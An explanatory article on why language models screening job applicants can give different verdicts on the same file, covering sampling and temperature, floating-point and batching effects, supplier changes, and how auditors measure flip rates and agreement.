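# Run-to-run variation in language model decisions about people, and what it means for fairness

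## How a language model can decide one case two ways

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Employers use these models to screen résumés, one of the tasks covered by the fairness benchmark *HALF* (2025). Other organisations use them to sort complaints, mark essays, check benefit claims or assess documents in legal work. In each task, the model receives a file about a person and returns an outcome, usually with reasons. A run is one complete pass of a file through the system. Two runs of the same file can produce different outcomes, which is called run-to-run variation.

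Suppose an applicant named Dana Reyes, who has managed IT departments for fifteen years, applies for a mid-level IT job. The employer's system sends a language model the résumé, a short job description, and the question of whether to offer an interview. The answer is yes. An hour later, because of a clerical error, the system sends the same résumé again, and the answer is no. Nobody at the company changed anything in between, and the answers can differ without a malfunction.

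### From the next word to a verdict

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the candidates "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

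The program then picks one of these words. It can always take the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means picking a word at random according to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up 44 times in 100, "the" 33 times, and so on. The program adds the chosen word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word based on the longer text. It repeats these steps to produce a whole page of reasoning.

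Sampling is a deliberate choice. Greedy text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, tends to be generic and repetitive, and for most tasks people prefer something with a little more variety. How much chance enters is set by the temperature. Before applying softmax, the program divides every raw score by this number. A small number stretches the gaps between the scores and favours the front-runner, while a large one squeezes the gaps and brings the candidates level. For the four toy words the effect looks like this:

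| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Sampling divides by the temperature, which is impossible at 0, so by convention temperature 0 means greedy decoding. In theory, the same model given the same text must then produce the same output every time. Real services do not always do so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its *Migration guide* that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models, so the random choice of words cannot be the only source of variation.

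Many operators cannot change the temperature setting. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, Anthropic rejects any request that sets the temperature to something other than its default, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave the setting out. According to a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature setting either. A firm may therefore be unable to comply if an auditor asks it to set the temperature to zero.

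A language model's verdict is a predicted word, like the rest of its output. In the simplest design, the operator gives the model a text that ends "Should the company interview this applicant? Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Jurafsky and Martin describe sorting sentences into positive and negative the same way. If the supplier reveals the probabilities, the operator can read the split between yes and no in a single step. In most systems built on newer models, the model first writes a chain of reasoning, perhaps several paragraphs long, and then a verdict that depends on both the résumé and that reasoning.

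### How one word changes the outcome

In both runs, the model begins by noting Reyes's fifteen years in management. In one, it then writes that it is only deciding whether to interview Reyes, which sets a lower bar than hiring. It goes through the skills, finds that they match, and accepts. In the other, it writes that Reyes may be too senior for a mid-level job, questions whether such a person would stay, and rejects. Both the point about interviewing and the point about seniority are realistic. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes sentences like each of them from a model screening résumés for a mid-level IT position.

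Two runs on the same case can diverge at a single word. Suppose both have produced "After fifteen years in management, the applicant is", and the next word is "experienced" with probability 0.6 or "overqualified" with probability 0.4. Either word makes a sensible sentence, but the model then predicts every later word from text that includes the chosen one, so words that fit with it become more likely.

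In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a word of this kind a forking token. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state will answer Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. They remark that a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the rest of the story to fit the slip, but a language model might.

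The word at the fork need not look important. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an arithmetic problem about a birthday party, with two continuations that both start "There are 4 friends". One goes on with a comma and forgets to count the host. The other goes on with "invited", and the host stays in the sum. (The continuations come from one small model before and after an adjustment that weakens its preference for common words, so this is a fork that the experimenters steered. In ordinary use sampling can do the same thing by chance.)

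An early word changes the odds of each outcome but does not always settle the decision. Models that reason at length sometimes write "wait" and go back over a step, so a run that opened with "overqualified" may still end in an interview.

### The acceptance probability

Those odds can be put into numbers. Say that 80% of the continuations after "experienced" end in yes, and 25% of those after "overqualified". Then Reyes's overall chance of an interview is

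0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58.

This is Reyes's acceptance probability, *p*: the share of runs in which the case would get the favourable outcome if the operator ran it very many times. A real chain of reasoning has hundreds of places where it could branch, but the sum has the same form. For every chain *c* that the model could write about the file, multiply the probability of that chain by the probability of a yes at the end of it, and add up the results:

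*p* = Σ P(*c*) × P(yes | *c*).

The uncertainty is mostly in the first factor, which chain of reasoning gets written. By the end of a run, the second factor, the chance of yes given the reasoning so far, is usually close to 0 or 1. After three paragraphs on why Reyes is overqualified, "no" is nearly certain to follow. As Bigelow and colleagues point out, the words already written largely determine the last few words of an answer, so any earlier uncertainty barely shows there. An operator who measured the model's confidence at the moment of the verdict would find it very high in both of Reyes's runs, even though one verdict was yes and the other was no.

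This is why an outcome is described as one draw from a distribution. Macar and colleagues make the point about interpreting models in general: a prompt determines a range of possible chains of reasoning, each with its own probability, and a single run shows one of them. In ordinary use, nobody sees the others. The employer runs a file once, because one run produces an answer, and Reyes receives the same letter whether *p* was 0.58 or 0.99. Sometimes even the one chain is hidden, because Anthropic by default omits the reasoning text from responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, though users can ask for a summary.

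Two runs give only a rough estimate of an applicant's *p*. One acceptance in two runs may suggest a *p* of 0.5, but an applicant whose *p* is 0.2 or 0.8 would also get a split result about one time in three. Reyes's two letters show that both outcomes are possible, but they are little evidence of which is more likely.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step, but this does not always lead to the most likely decision. Suppose the model might open its assessment of another applicant with "overqualified" (probability 0.4), "experienced" (0.3) or "capable" (0.3), and only "overqualified" leads to a rejection. Under sampling, this applicant gets an interview six times in ten, but greedy decoding always opens with "overqualified" and so always rejects them. *p* therefore describes a case together with a particular system, and the same person may have a different *p* if the model,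 the wording of the instructions or the temperature changes.

### Scores and cutoffs

Many systems ask for a number instead of a yes or no. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, uses both a plain shortlisting decision and a suitability score from 0 to 100. It connects them with the rule "shortlist if the score is at least *t*", where *t* is the cutoff. Employers can set the cutoff themselves. For example, in a test described in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a commercial platform was meant to reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10.

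The model writes its score as text, word by word, so the score varies for the same reasons as a verdict. Suppose ten runs of Reyes's file give 64, 66, 68, 69, 71, 72, 73, 74, 76 and 78. With a cutoff of 70, six of the ten runs end in an interview. A cutoff of 60 would lead to an interview in all ten, and a cutoff of 80 in none. The same variation in scores changes the decision from run to run only when the cutoff falls within their range.

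A fourteen-point swing in an applicant's score therefore has no effect if the score stays well away from the cutoff, and the applicant never learns of it. But if the cutoff is 70, a two-point change from 69 to 71 turns a rejection into an interview. A close case is one whose acceptance probability is far from both 0 and 1, or whose score is near the cutoff. Reyes is a close case if the cutoff is 70 and a safe one if it is 60, even with the same résumé and model.

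If the employer ranks applicants and interviews the ten highest scorers, the cutoff is the tenth-highest score, which can also vary from run to run. Reyes can then lose an interview because another applicant's run happened to produce a high score.

### Variation, bias and error

Reyes's two letters are an example of random variation, because the input is identical, the outcome differs, and the direction of the difference follows no pattern. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass R. Sunstein wrote a book about the same thing in human judgment, which they called noise. Harvard Law School's page about the book, *Noise*, defines the term as "variability in judgments that should be identical".

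Systematic bias shifts decisions in one direction. In an interview with Thought Economics, Sunstein compares it to a scale that always shows you as a little heavier than you are. A noisy scale would instead give a different reading each time you stepped on it. A language model would show systematic bias if changing only the name on Reyes's résumé lowered *p* from 0.58 to 0.45. Individual runs under either name would still come out both ways, so no single rejection would reveal the bias. Detecting it requires comparing many runs under one name with many under the other.

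The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* uses the example of a fingerprint analyst to distinguish noise from bias. It is noise if the analyst sees the same print twice, with no other information, and calls it a match one day and inconclusive another, and bias if the analyst changes the verdict after hearing what the ballistics evidence suggests. An auditor of a language model can similarly check whether anything in the input changed between two decisions.

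Plain error means getting the facts or the rule wrong. Suppose the job requires a network certificate, Reyes's résumé lists one on its second page, and the model writes that there is none. The model might make this mistake in one run out of five, which adds to the variation. If it makes the mistake in every run, Reyes has a *p* of 0 and the decisions are consistently wrong, so consistency alone is poor evidence that a system works. Someone has to check the résumé to catch this kind of mistake.

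Random variation, bias and error can all be present in one decision. Running the same file repeatedly exposes random variation, comparing different files or groups of files exposes bias, and comparing decisions with the correct answer exposes error. Close cases often have no correct answer. Two sensible recruiters could disagree about whether to interview someone with Reyes's background without either being mistaken, although it is still odd for one system to give both answers.

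### What can vary besides the outcome

A model's stated reasons for an outcome can also vary between runs, even when the outcome is the same. Suppose both of Reyes's runs had ended in rejection, one for too much seniority and the other for too little experience with cloud software. A log of outcomes would show perfect agreement, but if Reyes wanted to contest the decision or improve the résumé, the reason to address would depend on which run the employer happened to keep.

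The answer can also depend on which model the employer chose. Another model that makes good decisions just as often might have answered differently about Reyes. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Rerunning the file through the employer's model can't reveal the disagreement, because that model could accept Reyes in all of a thousand runs even if the other model would reject Reyes every time.

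## Finding where the variation comes from

The same model, given the same instructions, answered yes to Dana Reyes's file and then no. To find out why, an auditor keeps everything in the system fixed except one thing and runs the file again. But much of the system usually belongs to the model's supplier, so the auditor can fix only the parts the supplier exposes.

### Chance in the choice of words

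Sampling is the easiest source to test where the supplier allows it. A tester can run Reyes's file fifty times at the usual temperature and fifty times at 0. If the first fifty runs split 29 to 21 and the second fifty all agree, sampling was producing the split.

The test goes wrong if the temperature setting of 0 never reaches the model. If the provider rejects the setting, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 4.7, this does little harm because the auditor sees the rejection. Silent failures are worse. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to 0 on every call, but DeepSeek states in its documentation that its reasoning model accepts the setting without an error and ignores it. Requests to Claude Sonnet 5 also lose the setting if they go through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, according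 to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

The fault can also lie in the auditor's own software. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains that, until May 2026, the company's toolkit for building AI agents treated a temperature of 0 as unset when calling Claude models and used a default near 1 instead. An auditor using it would have reported a temperature of 0 for results sampled at that default. It is safer to log the request exactly as it was sent and to check whether that particular model applies the setting.

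With some models, the auditor can still set a temperature. GPT-5.2 accepts one if the user switches off its reasoning, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, but the auditor is then testing a different system from the one that reasoned about Reyes. If no configuration lets the auditor control the temperature, repeated runs still show the total variation in outcomes, but not how much of it comes from sampling.

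### Sums that depend on their order

Some variation remains even when the temperature is truly 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four Google and Anthropic models on Google's cloud and had them judge chatbot answers, ten times per item at temperature 0. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but rounding is the main suspected one.

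A computer stores a limited number of digits for each value and rounds off the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can add 1,000, 4 and 4 in two ways. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.

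Real formats keep more digits than the toy machine, but sometimes only slightly more. BF16, a 16-bit format that suppliers commonly use to run models, has roughly the same precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. The total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if 1.0 is added to one of them first. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

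The order of the sums can change between two identical requests because the server may process them in batches of different sizes. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its software picks the fastest way of dividing up the sums for a batch of that size. Many engineers had blamed the chip, whose cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that this explanation mostly fails for language models, because repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives identical results every time.

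*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two cores share the work and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If three other requests are in the batch, there is enough work for each core to take whole requests, so one core adds the four numbers from left to right, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Reyes's result can therefore depend on how many other requests the server was handling at that moment.

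To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The lab then replaced the addition routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

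The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method within weeks. They cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Even so, deterministic operation is used mostly for debugging and verification, according to *LLM-42* (2026). In one of that paper's tests, a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slow routines and cut the server's output by 56%.

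Zhao and colleagues found a more efficient method. They kept the fast routines and padded every batch to the same size while the model generates its answer, so the software always divides the sums in the same way. Their system handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant systems. Their guarantee covers only changes in traffic, so a different chip, software version or number format can still change the answer.

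Changing the hardware or batch size can change a model's accuracy substantially, even at temperature 0. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a small reasoning model on a mathematics contest, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve was about 9 percentage points in 16-bit precision (BF16) and zero in 32-bit precision (FP32). In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

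In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the hardware the same and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16 (both are 16-bit). Repeated runs within either format matched bit for bit. Between formats, 49% to 100% of answers differed, depending on the model and the task. For one model on school mathematics, 19% of final answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. An auditor who replays a logged decision on a machine using the other format may therefore fail to reproduce it, even though each machine gives the same output every time.

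An auditor with a copy of the model can separate these causes at temperature 0 by running Reyes's file alone several times, then in batches of 8 and 32, and then on another chip or in another format. If the answers agree when the file runs alone but differ when it runs in a batch, batching is the cause. A customer of a hosted service can't run these tests and sees only the variation that remains at temperature 0.

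### When a rounding error changes a decision

Different wording does Reyes no harm if the outcome stays the same. Zhang and Chu (2026) asked in *Same Model, Different People* how often numerical differences change the decision itself. They use the term "numerical execution contract" for everything that fixes how a computer carries out a model's calculations, including the number formats, order of addition, chip and software.

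They turned public records on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions into short texts, each ending in a question with two possible answer words. They took the score directly from the model's preference between the two words. The model wrote no reasoning and nothing was sampled, so the design excluded two of the largest sources of variation. They then varied the contract while keeping the model, records and cutoff fixed.

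A short derivation shows which decisions numerical error could change. Let *s* be the score from a very precise reference calculation, *t* the cutoff, and *δ* the numerical error. The system in use computes *s* + *δ* and accepts when this sum is at least *t*.

- A yes becomes a no when *s* ≥ *t* but *s* + *δ* < *t*. Then *s* − *t* is at least 0 and smaller than −*δ*, so the error is negative and larger than the distance to the cutoff.
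- A no becomes a yes when *s* < *t* but *s* + *δ* ≥ *t*. Then *t* − *s* is above 0 and at most *δ*.

Either way, a flip requires

|*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|.

An error can change a decision only if it moves the score toward the cutoff and is at least as large as the score's distance from it. If the cutoff is 0.500 and Reyes scores 0.503, an error of −0.004 turns the acceptance into a rejection. An error of +0.004 leaves the acceptance in place, and neither error changes the decision for an applicant at 0.600. The number of people affected depends on the size of the errors, how many people score near the cutoff, and whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. When one small neural network ran on an Apple chip that cuts digits off instead of rounding them, 31 employment decisions changed, all in the same direction.

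Zhang and Chu scored 204,204 records with a language model of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). On one type of chip, they found the following changes from the reference:

| Arithmetic | Decisions changed | Cost per million decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict FP32 | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 (FP32 with coarser multiplication) | 41 | $9.81 |
| BF16, in a standard serving program | 448 | $12.93 |
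| FP8, in the same program | 3,654 | $12.40 |

Strict FP32 also changed nothing on the two other chips tested. With TF32, 39 decisions changed on a second chip, but only about 22 of them were among the 41 that changed on the first, so which people got a different decision depended partly on the hardware.

FP8 is an 8-bit format that makes models cheaper to run by rounding both the stored weights and the intermediate calculations much more heavily. It changed 3,654 of the smaller model's decisions, which is still under 2%. The most striking result came from a second model, with 24 billion parameters. On 20,000 employment records, this model selected 45% of people under strict FP32 and 54% under FP8, a net gain of about 1,900 people. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Zhang and Chu had set a tolerance of 5 points, so the model failed this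 fairness test under FP32 and passed it under FP8.

Zhang and Chu warn against concluding that FP8 is fairer. The gap narrowed largely because FP8 selected more people overall. When they made it select the same number as FP32, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. Every pass-or-fail result that changed at the preset cutoffs was also so close to the tolerance that a different sample of records could have changed it. No configuration changed a result under the four-fifths rule, the American rule of thumb that compares groups' selection rates in hiring. They say that ordinary changes of precision do not routinely reverse an audit's conclusions, and they did not observe a real hiring system.

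They warn that a company could search for a configuration under which it passes the audit. They propose that the auditor, not the company, list the permitted configurations before scoring, run each at least twice, and report the full range of results. If the supplier later moves the model to another chip or format, the audit has to be checked again.

The reassuring zero applies to systems that read a score in one step. When a model writes out its reasoning, the same condition applies at every token, and the choice of token changes if the gap between the two leading candidate tokens is smaller than the numerical disturbance between them. Du and colleagues found that the median gap was about 5.9 where a small model's answers agreed across formats and about 0.00001 where they differed. Once the answers diverge, the model reasons from different text, so the final scores may differ by ten points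 out of 100. The inequality still holds, but *δ* is no longer tiny, so the arithmetic can change the decision about Reyes even if Reyes's score is not close to the cutoff.

### Changes made by the supplier

A supplier can also change the system even if the operator changes nothing. Many services let customers request a model by a general name, which may later point to a newer version, or by a dated one. A dated name helps, but other parts of the system can still change. The supplier Cohere warns that "under-the-hood updates" may stop outputs from being repeatable even when a customer fixes the random seed.

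Anthropic announced one such change to models that kept their names. According to its *Release notes* (2026), text from Claude Opus 4.7 and two other existing models has carried a watermark on certain platforms since November 3, 2026. Text from one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may lack the watermark if the user changes the temperature, which suggests that the watermark works through the model's choice of words. It is unknown whether the watermark alters any decisions about people.

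Unannounced changes are harder to confirm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that users complained for weeks in the spring of 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse. Anthropic denied that it had made any changes to free up computing power for other projects. We can't tell from the complaints alone what happened, because anyone who uses a system with varying outputs for long enough will get a series of poor results even if the system hasn't changed.

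An operator can detect changes in the system by keeping a fixed set of test files, including some close cases, and running them many times every month. Suppose Reyes's file gets a yes in 58 of 100 runs in March and 49 of 100 in April. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. A fall to 25, or a simultaneous drop across many files, would point to a change in the system. The operator should also log the model version that the service reports with each answer, because a change in version may show when the shift happened.

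### Errors carried from one step to the next

Many systems split the work. One call to a model extracts facts from the résumé into a form, and a second call scores the form without seeing the résumé. Suppose the first step records Reyes's fifteen years of management correctly in nine runs out of ten and writes "5 years" in the tenth. If the second step accepts 62% of the time on the correct form and 22% on the wrong one, Reyes's acceptance probability is

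0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.58.

An auditor who sees only the outcomes can't distinguish this system from one that extracts the résumé's contents correctly every time but splits 58 to 42 on the decision across runs. A better extraction step would fix the first system but wouldn't help the second.

To tell them apart, the auditor saves the form from each run. The auditor can then compare the forms from fifty extractions to measure the variation in the first step, and score one saved form fifty times to measure the variation in the second. Some operators extract the facts once and store the form, so reruns can make the system look more stable than it is. If the stored form has "5 years" on it, every later run repeats the mistake.

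### Changes that should not matter

The last source is a change in the input that should not matter to a recruiter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can react to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and that removing a comma can change the output. Such changes happen easily, for example when an applicant uploads a PDF instead of a Word file and the conversion adds line breaks. Auditors can introduce changes too. Asking a model to explain its answer can affect how well it performs, so an auditor who adds that request is no longer testing the employer's system.

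Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity as a separate source of variation. With only one run of each wording, the answers might differ even if the wording had no effect, so the auditor needs several harmless rewordings and many runs of each. If five versions of Reyes's file, run fifty times each, get a yes in 52% to 64% of runs, sampling alone could explain the spread, but if the shares range from 30% to 80%, the wording is changing the decision.

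The effect of option order should be tested with the same comparison. In a pilot test, Ayyagari had a model compare two chatbots' answers repeatedly and then swapped which answer came first. The verdicts flipped at almost the same rate in both orders, 2.86% and 2.89%, and the same chatbot won overall, so a preference for one position did not explain the flips. But one chatbot was clearly stronger, so Ayyagari could not rule out an order effect between closely matched options, such as many of the candidates on a recruiter's shortlist.

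## Measuring how often the outcome changes

Dana Reyes's two letters could come from a system whose decisions vary between runs for a handful of applicants or for most of them. To find out which, an auditor runs many people's files many times and counts the outcomes. The choice of measure matters because the same system can look almost four times as unstable on one common measure as on another.

### Setting up the test

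The test should use files like those the system handles in practice, and the simplest way to get them is to draw at random from recent applications. Most changes happen in close cases, and a random draw may contain few of these, so the auditor should add more. To find them, the auditor can run a pilot in which a large batch of files is processed three times each, then pick out every file that received different decisions or scored near the cutoff. The main test should use only new runs. Some files received different decisions in the pilot by chance, and including those runs would make the files look less stable than they are.

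Everything else stays fixed, including the model version, the instructions, the settings and the text of each résumé after conversion. The settings should match the employer's, so a system that normally samples at the default temperature should be tested at that temperature. If the system looks anything up during a run, such as an applicant's web page, the auditor saves a copy and supplies it every time. Each run starts in a new session, because a model that can read its previous answer may repeat it. The test should be finished within days, because the system may be updated. Talenteria, a recruitment platform, told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month.

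Some runs produce no usable outcome. At one stage, Ayyagari's software could not find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, because the model was not required to give its verdict in a fixed format. An auditor who drops such runs may also drop the hardest cases, so these runs belong in the results as a separate outcome.

Estimating how many applicants a rerun would affect takes many files but only two runs of each, while estimating one person's acceptance probability takes many runs of one file. If Reyes's true *p* is 0.58, the share of acceptances in 20 runs will land within 11 percentage points of it about two times in three. With 100 runs, it will land within 5 points equally often. A sensible plan is to run every file twice and then run the close ones another 50 or 100 times.

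The results should list the number of runs and the number of favourable outcomes for every file, because the average rate of changed outcomes can be the same whether a system is slightly unreliable for everyone or random for a minority. If every applicant had a 0.92 probability of a favourable outcome, about 15% would get a different outcome on a second run. The figure would be the same if the system were perfectly consistent for 70% of applicants and gave the other 30% a probability of 0.5.

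### Stability and flip rate

Stability is the share of runs that give a file's most common outcome. If a file gets fourteen rejections and six acceptances, its stability is 14/20, or 70%. For a yes-or-no decision, stability can't fall below 50%.

The flip rate is the probability that two runs of the same file give different outcomes. This can happen in two ways. The first run can be a yes and the second a no, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the first a no and the second a yes, with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. Adding them gives

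flip rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Over very many runs, stability approaches the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. If *s* is the stability and *f* is the flip rate, then *f* = 2*s*(1 − *s*), so a stability of 70% means a flip rate of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. The reverse conversion is *s* = (1 + √(1 − 2*f*))/2. Reyes, with a *p* of 0.58, has a flip rate of 49%, close to a fair coin's 50%.

When a decision has a stability of 70%, a rerun has a 42% chance of changing the outcome. There is a 21% chance that the first run gives the majority outcome and the rerun does not, and a 21% chance of the reverse. The figure would be 30% only if the first run were certain to have given the majority outcome.

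With few runs, both measures make a system look more consistent than it is. A file with a *p* of 0.5 has a true stability of 50%, but at least two of any three runs must agree, and the observed stability over three runs averages 75%. The flip rate can be corrected by counting the pairs of runs that differ. With 14 rejections and 6 acceptances, 14 × 6 = 84 of the 190 possible pairs differ, or 44%. This estimate is correct on average for any number of runs. Putting the observed share of acceptances into 2*p*(1 − *p*) instead gives an estimate that is on average 5% too low with 20 runs and a third too low with three.

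### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer runs all the files through the system twice. For 700 applicants, *p* is 0.02 or 0.98, so the outcome is nearly certain. For 200 it is 0.2 or 0.8, and for the last 100 it is 0.5.

| Applicants | Acceptance probability | Flip rate | Expected changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 0.02 or 0.98 | 3.92% | 27 |
| 200 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 32% | 64 |
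| 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | | 14.1% | 141 |

About 141 people get a different outcome the second time. Of these, 114 are among the 300 close cases. The other 27 are among the 700 near-certain cases, where each person's chance of a different outcome is small but the group is large.

An auditor who tests extra close cases has to correct for the oversampling. If half the tested files come from the 300 close cases and half from the other 700, the unweighted average flip rate is 21%. Weighting each group by its real share of applicants gives the correct rate of 14%.

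The formula 2*s*(1 − *s*) converts one person's stability, *s*, into a flip rate, but it doesn't work for averages. The average stability of these 1,000 people is 89.6%, which the formula would convert into a flip rate of 18.6%, well above the true 14.1%. Comparing two published tests that use different measures therefore requires the results for each person.

An employer can estimate the 14% without knowing any applicant's *p* by running 1,000 randomly drawn files twice each and counting how often the two outcomes differ. The estimate will usually fall between 12% and 16%. But two runs per file give almost no information about any particular applicant.

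### Cases that ever change

Some researchers call a case unstable if any of its runs differs from the others. The trouble with this definition is that the number of unstable cases grows with the number of runs. All *n* runs of a file agree with probability

*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and this shrinks as *n* rises unless *p* is exactly 0 or 1. At a *p* of 0.9, three runs all agree 73% of the time and twenty runs only 12% of the time. A tester who stops at three would usually call the file stable, and one who goes on to twenty would usually call it unstable. The flip rate is 18% in both tests.

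| Stability | Flip rate | All 3 runs agree | All 20 runs agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 3.9% | 94% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% | 73% | 12% |
| 80% | 32% | 52% | 1% |
| 70% | 42% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.0002% |

Among the 1,000 applicants, the expected number whose outcome ever changes is 141 with two runs, 212 with three and 530 with twenty. A newspaper could truthfully report that the system is inconsistent for 14% of applicants or for 53%, depending on whether the test used two runs or twenty, so the percentage means little without the number of runs.

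A run of identical outcomes does not prove that a system is consistent. If it accepts the same file 20 times in a row, its true rejection rate for that file could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A run of 100 acceptances lowers that limit to about 3%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement can also be high by chance when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose an employer rejects 95% of applicants. Two programs that ignored the résumés and each rejected 95% of applicants at random would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use these numbers to show that 90% observed agreement can be worse than chance.

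They prefer Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that subtracts the agreement chance would produce. Leaving aside a small correction for sample size, the formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, which for yes-or-no decisions is the share of pairs of runs on the same file that differ. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the share of pairs that differ when drawn at random from the pooled outcomes of all applicants. Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as random pairs do. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good agreement and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

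For the 1,000 applicants, *D*ₒ is the flip rate of 0.141. If the system accepts half of them overall, *D*ₑ is 0.5, so alpha is 1 − 0.141/0.5 = 0.72. In the example with 95% rejections, *D*ₒ is 0.10 and *D*ₑ is 0.095, which gives an alpha of −0.05.

For ratings on an ordered scale, alpha can give larger disagreements more weight, so that a change from "strong hire" to "no hire" counts more than one from "hire" to "leaning hire". It also works with any number of runs, even if some are missing. But it depends heavily on who is in the sample. Adding 9,000 applicants whom the system rejects every time raises alpha from 0.72 to 0.85, although a second run still gives 141 of the original 1,000 a different outcome. A report that gives alpha should therefore also give the flip rate.

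### Tests of hiring tools

In January and February 2026, Privacy International tested Talenteria and Manatal, two platforms that score applicants against a job listing. Its staff created ten identical listings for a technologist and ten for a legal officer. For each role, ten invented applicants with the same CV applied, one to each listing. On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal gave eight of the ten technologists the same score, a 28% match. But when staff submitted identical copies of a technologist CV written by ChatGPT, Manatal's scores included 55% and 78%.

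The technologist's variation should not matter at Talenteria's cutoff of 6, because every score was far below it. Two of the ten legal officer runs scored under 6. If the other eight passed, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs would have different outcomes, a flip rate of 36%. With only ten runs, though, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The platform did not consistently apply its own cutoff either. It rejected only two of the technologists, both with scores of 2.83, and did not reject others with the same score. It also failed to sort three of the legal officers into any category. An auditor who recorded only the scores would have missed this, so the log should also include the final outcome.

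Privacy International also read the same scripted answers to Talenteria's AI interviewer in 16 sessions. The legal officer's interview scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The sessions were not strictly identical, because the interviewer sometimes asked a question twice or stalled until the candidate prompted it. Talenteria replied that it had since moved to a newer model and changed its scoring, so some results might not apply to the current product. Manatal did not reply.

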